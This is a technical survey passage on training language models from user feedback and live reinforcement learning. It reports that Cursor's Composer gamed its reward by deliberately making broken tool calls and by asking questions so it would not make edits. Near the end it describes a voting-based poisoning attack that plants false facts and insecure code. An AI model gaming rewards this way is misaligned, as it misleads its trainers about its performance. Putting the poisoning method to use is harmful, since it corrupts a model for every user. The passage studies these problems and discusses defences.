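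Tests also cover only part of what developers want. During Composer 2's training, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct habits like these. Tests can also reject reasonable solutions, because real requests are vague and a test may be written for only one interpretation. The median task description in CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark, has 390 characters, while the medians for the public benchmarks it examined are at least 1,185.

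A correct result can also follow from faulty reasoning. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solutions to mathematics problems. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 27.3% contained at least one faulty step. Rewarding only the final answer makes those faulty steps more likely, along with the sound ones.

Their method therefore adds a label for each step. The log-ratio of a solution is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, so training can treat each step as a short response to everything before it:

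```
Step-KTO loss  =  KTO loss on the whole solution  +  average KTO loss on the steps
```

Each step is labeled good or bad and compared with a reference point for steps. Suppose a four-step solution reaches the correct answer even though its third step is wrong. Plain KTO raises the probability of all four steps. The additional step-level term lowers the probability of the third step and raises the others further.

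Lin and colleagues trained the model for three rounds on its own solutions. A larger Llama model marked the steps using reference solutions.

| | Before training | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 53.4% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| AMC23, correct answers | 35.0% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Correct MATH-500 answers with a faulty step | 27.3% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

The lead over KTO is 13 of 500 problems on MATH-500 and 5 of 40 on AMC23, so chance could explain much of both. Plain KTO also achieved most of the reduction in faulty steps. Step labels seem to help a little, but the checker still found an error in one in five solutions with correct answers.

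Each of an agent's tool calls either succeeds or returns an error, which gives a rough label for that step. These labels could be useful in long tasks, where Cursor found that one failed call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. But a call that returns an error isn't necessarily a bad step. Programmers often start looking for a bug by running a test that fails, and a policy penalized for every failed test could learn not to run any.

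### Composer: updates every five hours

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they also train the agent on live users mainly because sandboxes imitate a programmer's computer better than they imitate the programmer. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, convert users' reactions into rewards, and update the model's weights. They release the new version only if it shows no significant decline on their benchmarks. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data stay on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy enough to require large batches.

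Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The company again reported these figures itself, without margins of error. Measuring effects this small takes a lot of traffic. If 60% of edits stayed in the code before the change and the first figure is a relative increase, each version would need about 10,000 independent edits for the difference to exceed the margin of error. If the training reward used the same signals as the test, the test would also miss some faults, as OpenAI's live test of GPT-4o did.

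Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided the negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 10% chance of success has an average reward of −0.8, while a discarded example has no effect on training, just like a reward of 0. A broken call would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing works the same way, but by design. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

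In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this while monitoring the share and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

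They argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. They also treat each exploit as evidence of a flaw in the reward. The argument is convincing for faults that users notice, such as an agent that won't edit code, but less so for faults that users like or overlook, such as flattery or a hidden security flaw. A five-hour cycle is also too short to catch a bug that appears a month later.

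### Direct signals and a reward model compared on live users

The best live comparison of the two approaches comes from a recommender system. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the OneRec Team, describes a model that chooses short videos for users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. Like a language model, it generates sequences of tokens, and each sequence of three identifies a video to recommend.

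The team tested one version trained with a reward model, one trained directly on users' behaviour, and one trained on both. For the direct signal, a video scored +1 if the user watched it for unusually long compared with other videos of similar length, −1 if the user pressed "dislike", and 0 otherwise. The table shows changes in the main app relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

| | Reward model | Direct signals | Both |
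|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Each version improved most on what its reward measured. The reward model combined several goals, while the direct signal depended mainly on viewing time. Because the two rewards differed in content as well as source, the results don't show whether direct feedback is generally better or worse. Some of the gains came from the new model design, which all three versions shared.

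A separate test gives clearer evidence that on-policy data helps. The team trained one version only on users' reactions to videos chosen by the older recommendation system, and another on about the same amount of data that included reactions to OneRec's own choices.

| | Older system's choices only | OneRec's choices included |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Videos viewed | −0.9% | +0.7% |
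| Likes | −0.2% | +2.9% |
| Comments | −5.0% | +6.4% |

Total viewing time was an exception, with a gain of 1.05% from the older system's data and 0.65% with OneRec's own choices included.

The older system was too complex for the team to recover the probabilities behind its choices. They used the current model's probability instead, which makes every importance weight 1 and removes the correction. Disliked videos could then make training unstable. When a disliked token already had a probability of 1%, the gradient on its score was still 0.99, close to the maximum. The team's fix reduces that gradient to 0.01. Like TOPR, it stops training from pushing down responses that are already rare.

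In another test, OneRec-V2 handled all of a group's requests. Likes and comments rose sharply, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little viewing history, fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in a lighter version. A system that learns only from reactions to its own choices gets little evidence about anything it rarely shows. A chat model trained this way could likewise stop using a style of answer before enough users had seen it to judge it.

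## Learning from what users write after a response

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to answer the question "Is water wet?" with YES or NO. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." If a developer converts this message into a thumbs-down, training lowers the probability of the whole response, including the word "YES", which the user didn't object to. At the first update, KTO would push down every token in the response with equal weight. The user's message shows that the fault lies in the words after "YES" and that a better response would be "YES" alone.

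The methods described earlier use such complaints to write a better answer and pair it with the original. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead train on the complaint directly, without a second response.

### Self-distillation from the follow-up message

A chatbot can usually correct its answer after a user complains, but it makes the same mistake with the next user. Kleine Buening and colleagues train the model to respond as if it had already read the complaint. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the user's follow-up message added to its prompt.

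For a prompt x, a response y and a follow-up message o, the method has four steps:

1. Run the policy over the response and record the probability of each token.
2. Add the follow-up to the prompt, with a note that it is a future user message that should guide the answer. Run the policy over the same response again.
3. For each token, subtract the first log-probability from the second.
4. Make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.

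With y_i as the token at position i, the formulas are:

```
A_i      =  log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens)  −  log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

update   ∝  sum over tokens of   A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)
```

A_i resembles the log-ratio s(x,y), but it compares the policy with itself rather than with the reference model. The table applies the formula, using invented probabilities, to the first three tokens of the chatbot's reply.

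| | YES | comma | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the follow-up | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability with the follow-up | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Difference in logs, A_i | +0.05 | −3.22 | −0.22 |

Almost all the correction falls on the comma, where the reply should have ended. The word "water" gets only a small penalty, because it is a natural continuation after the comma. "YES" becomes slightly more likely.

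The update also moves the policy's whole next-token distribution towards the informed one. For responses that the policy has just generated, the two descriptions give the same average update. In this example, the target is a policy that, with no complaint in the prompt, follows "YES" with a comma 2% of the time instead of 50%.

Follow-ups unrelated to the response should change the model little, because they barely affect the probabilities of the words in the response. In examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative differences when the user asked for a more formal email, but the differences were close to zero throughout when the user received an email draft and then asked for 27 × 4.

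### When the update tracks the user's reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the method to the usual goal of raising a reward under two assumptions. The first is that users tend to send messages that bring them a high reward, r(x,y,o). The second is that adding a message to the prompt changes the model's probabilities according to Bayes' rule:

```
P(o | x,y)   =  P(o | x) × exp( r(x,y,o) ) / Z(x,y)

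π(y | x,o)   =  π(y | x) × P(o | x,y) / P(o | x)
```

Put the first line into the second, take logarithms, and average over the messages that the user might send after this response:

```
average of [ log π(y|x,o) − log π(y|x) ]   =   r(x,y) − log Z(x,y)
```

The bracket is the sum of A_i over the response, and r(x,y) is the average of r(x,y,o). The method therefore follows the user's reward, except for the last term.

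Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions idealized. The result also has two weaknesses. First, Z(x,y) depends on the response as well as the prompt, so unlike Z(x) in DPO, it doesn't cancel when two responses share a prompt. Second, the left-hand side is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so even a response that every user dislikes gets an average of zero or more.

Bayes' rule can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose the policy answers "YES" half the time and "YES, water is wet." half the time, and users make the complaint only after the longer answer. Given the complaint, Bayes' rule assigns probability 1 to the longer answer, so training would reinforce the mistake. The method works in practice because the added note prompts the model to follow the complaint as an instruction. The support for the method therefore comes more from experiments than from this derivation.

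### Results on conversations from WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback's conversations. About 14,000 of the conversations included a follow-up message, and they yielded around 50,000 interactions, each with a prompt, a response and a follow-up. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

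| | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and code | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

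All four models improved on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, though the Olmo gains are small. Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain stands out, but the researchers had chosen the learning rate on that model and reused it for the others. Qwen3-4B also lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

The logged responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so users were complaining about other models' mistakes. The researchers didn't have the original probabilities, so they couldn't use importance weights to correct for the off-policy data, and they acknowledge that this biases the objective. Imitating ChatGPT made Qwen3-4B much worse in the test described earlier, so imitation doesn't explain the gains. The researchers compared their method only with imitation on these conversations, so the results don't show whether KTO or DPO would have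 done better.

WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected for signs of user feedback. When trained on a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 on IFEval, roughly half as much as when trained on the selected conversations. It also lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding with the random sample.

### Adapting to one user

The same update can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners, and trained Qwen3-4B on this user's replies. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. This matched or exceeded the original model's results when its prompt described the user. In another run, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions,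 and the model soon adapted.

Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated user, which commented on style after every response and on nothing else. The judge, also Qwen3-8B, had instructions to ignore factual correctness.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with three other models in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* and found win rates of 84.5% to 89.0% for plain self-distillation. Their method adds a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises the list as evidence arrives. With a summary of past conversations added, it reached 88.2% to 92.1%. When the models had to infer preferences from a user's choice of flights, the advantage fell to less than 1 percentage point for two of the three. A developer can also read the list and delete a wrong guess.

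### Training on the polarity or the content of complaints

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used KTO to train on the polarity of feedback (whether it was positive or negative) and compared this with training on its content. To train on content, they used GPT-4o-mini to generate a new answer to the original prompt based on each complaint, then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on these answers.

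GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the models that wrote the logged responses, so training on its answers could help even if the complaints were useless. To check this, the researchers also had it answer the same prompts without seeing the complaints, and had it answer randomly chosen prompts. Each of these fine-tuning sets came from 20,000 conversations.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn questions written by people. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

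| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **LMSYS** | | | | |
| KTO on polarity | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| New answers, complaint prompts | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
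| **WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO on polarity | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, using the complaint improved the result in three of four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its starting point. KTO clearly improved only the Mistral model trained on WildChat. The missed feedback and misplaced praise described earlier degraded its labels.

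Prompts that had drawn complaints were not clearly more useful than random ones either. They helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and they helped neither model on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints could teach a model to look for unstated wishes and follow the prompt less closely. A separate test with a reward model supports this explanation. On LMSYS, answers written using the user's complaint beat those written without it 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but 19% of the time when it was given only the original prompt. Fine-tuning also uses only the original prompt, so many of the answers written using complaints were poor examples of how to respond to it.

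### What could reconcile the two studies

The results differ partly because the comparisons differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model before training. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' use of complaints also succeeded in six of the eight cases in the table. Liu and colleagues' stricter test was whether complaints improve on what a stronger model would have written without them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment includes no stronger model, but it also lacks a control that uses follow-ups from the wrong conversations.

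Fine-tuning on a rewritten answer trains the model on every word, including details that suited one user, while self-distillation mainly affects the tokens whose probabilities depend on the follow-up. Self-distillation can still turn one person's wish into a general habit, as with the autumn poem earlier. Qwen3-4B's decline on mathematics and coding might be a mild form of the WildBench problem, but neither study used the other's benchmarks, so this is a guess.

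A later attempt at self-distillation gives reason for more caution. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, used the method to train Qwen3-8B on 15,000 examples from WildReward's dataset, which also comes from WildChat. The model's IFEval score fell from 82.55 to 79.82 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 44.51 to 41.76. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model also got worse.

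Li and colleagues used a different selection of conversations and trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so this isn't an exact replication. But it shows that the gains depend on details that the original experiments didn't vary.

### Deciding which feedback should change the model

Li and colleagues argue that one message can contain several kinds of feedback, and that each kind should affect the model differently. In their method, SLIFT, the model splits each message into separate points and sorts each point by whether every fully valid answer to the original prompt would have to satisfy it.

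- **Fix.** Every valid answer must satisfy it. "YES or NO only" belongs here, because the prompt had already asked for that.
- **Spec.** A valid answer could do without it, as with a request for an analogy from the kitchen.
- **Null.** It gives no reliable direction for answering the original prompt. Unclear remarks, new tasks and requests that conflict with the prompt belong here.

In the data for Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points were requirements of the first kind, 43% were optional wishes and 38% were neither. A user who asks for an email in English and then wants it in French has changed the request, so the method doesn't train the model to write in French.

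One LoRA adapter learns the requirements by self-distillation, with only the requirements in the teacher's prompt. A KL term keeps this adapter close to the original model. A second adapter learns from the optional wishes. It reads the prompt and the first adapter's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a revision, which the first adapter carries out.

| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Pro |
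|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.55 | 44.51 | 62.32 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 79.82 | 41.76 | 60.47 |
| Requirements only | 84.40 | 47.02 | 62.15 |
| Requirements and optional wishes, one adapter | 82.94 | 44.63 | 62.19 |
| Requirements and optional wishes, two adapters | 86.44 | 47.68 | 62.15 |

Adding optional wishes to the model's default behaviour removed nearly all the gain from learning the requirements. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation for their WildBench results. DPO on pairs made by rewriting the logged answers also made Qwen3-8B slightly worse on all three tests.

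Sorting the feedback may not account for the whole improvement over plain self-distillation. SLIFT also had the extra KL term and a learning rate ten times as high, and the full version can revise its answer before anyone judges it. With the Ministral model, it revised about 12% of answers on AlpacaEval 2. The second adapter also needs training examples in which the right decision is to change nothing. Without them, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 72.18.

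Li and colleagues also measured how much of the feedback a developer could use. They had another language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and could be acted on. Only 50.4% of the real feedback met all four conditions, compared with 97.0% of the feedback from a simulated user. Experiments with simulated users, such as those on personalisation, therefore probably overstate how fast a model can learn from real users.

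### Regenerating only the faulty part

Another limitation of scoring an existing response is that it teaches the model little about the right method when the solution goes wrong in its first line, because the later tokens all continue the mistake. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, measured this on mathematics problems. When the model initially succeeded in more than 60% of attempts, learning from its own solutions with a better-informed teacher worked well. On problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, this helped only marginally, while training on solutions written by the teacher helped substantially.

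In a test with invented facts, the model learned 4-token answers first, then 8-, 16- and 32-token answers, apparently because it could learn the end of an answer only after it had begun to produce the start.

Training on the teacher's whole solutions has the opposite problem. The model practises continuing text it would not have written, and may do badly when it has to continue its own. Hao and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. The model identifies the faulty part of its response and extracts a hint from the feedback. With the hint in its prompt, it rewrites only the faulty part, continuing from its own text before it, and training uses only the rewritten tokens. In the YES-or-NO example, "YES" would stay, and training would cover only the text after it.

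| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Best other method | Localised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of 8 benchmarks | 31.8 | 42.4 | 48.0 |
| Code, average of 4 tests | 13.0 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 18.0 | 46.8 | 52.4 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 22.9 | 25.6 | 33.1 |

Scores were lower when the teacher rewrote everything after the fault or started rewriting at a random point. The localised method changed fewer of the model's weights, and by smaller amounts.

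The feedback in these experiments came from reference solutions, program tests and simulated environments, not from chat users. A failed test is more reliable than a user's complaint, and a reference solution contains far more information. The method applies more directly to the results of an agent's tool calls than to a remark such as "this is too long", where no single part of the response is at fault.

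### False complaints and malicious feedback

All these methods assume that the user is right. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user replies "No, it's Sydney." If this reply lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.40, the A_i for "Canberra" is −0.86, and self-distillation makes the correct answer less likely for all users.

*Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the alternative answer the user offers. For short factual questions, the alternative answer accounts for almost all of the combined effect. A confident false correction would therefore do more damage in training than a reply that only says "you're wrong".

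*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model is challenged, the balance between giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much it may write before it answers. Even a challenge without new information can help if the model can reason before answering. Self-distillation doesn't allow this, because it scores the tokens of the old response immediately. A developer could first have the model work out whether each complaint is justified and skip those it rejects. Peng and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the labels of justified refusals. Having the model check complaints fails when it doesn't know the answer itself.

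Some users give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) shows that one ordinary user can change a feedback-trained model for everybody using only prompts and votes. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce the desired false answer, then votes for that answer whenever it appears. In the experiments, this taught the model invented facts and false financial news, and made its code less secure.

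Written feedback could make such attacks easier, since an attacker can state the false claim instead of waiting for the model to produce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the note that accompanies the follow-up to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but they didn't test this.

A simple first defence would be to limit each user's influence. If one person wrote 300 of the 3,000 complaints in the invented week, they would supply 10% of the training data. Keeping at most one complaint per user would reduce that share to below 0.04%, if the other 2,700 came from different people. An attacker with many accounts could still get round the limit. Requiring several unrelated users to make the same correction would be harder to defeat, but it would also exclude a correction from an expert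 who is the only person to notice an error.
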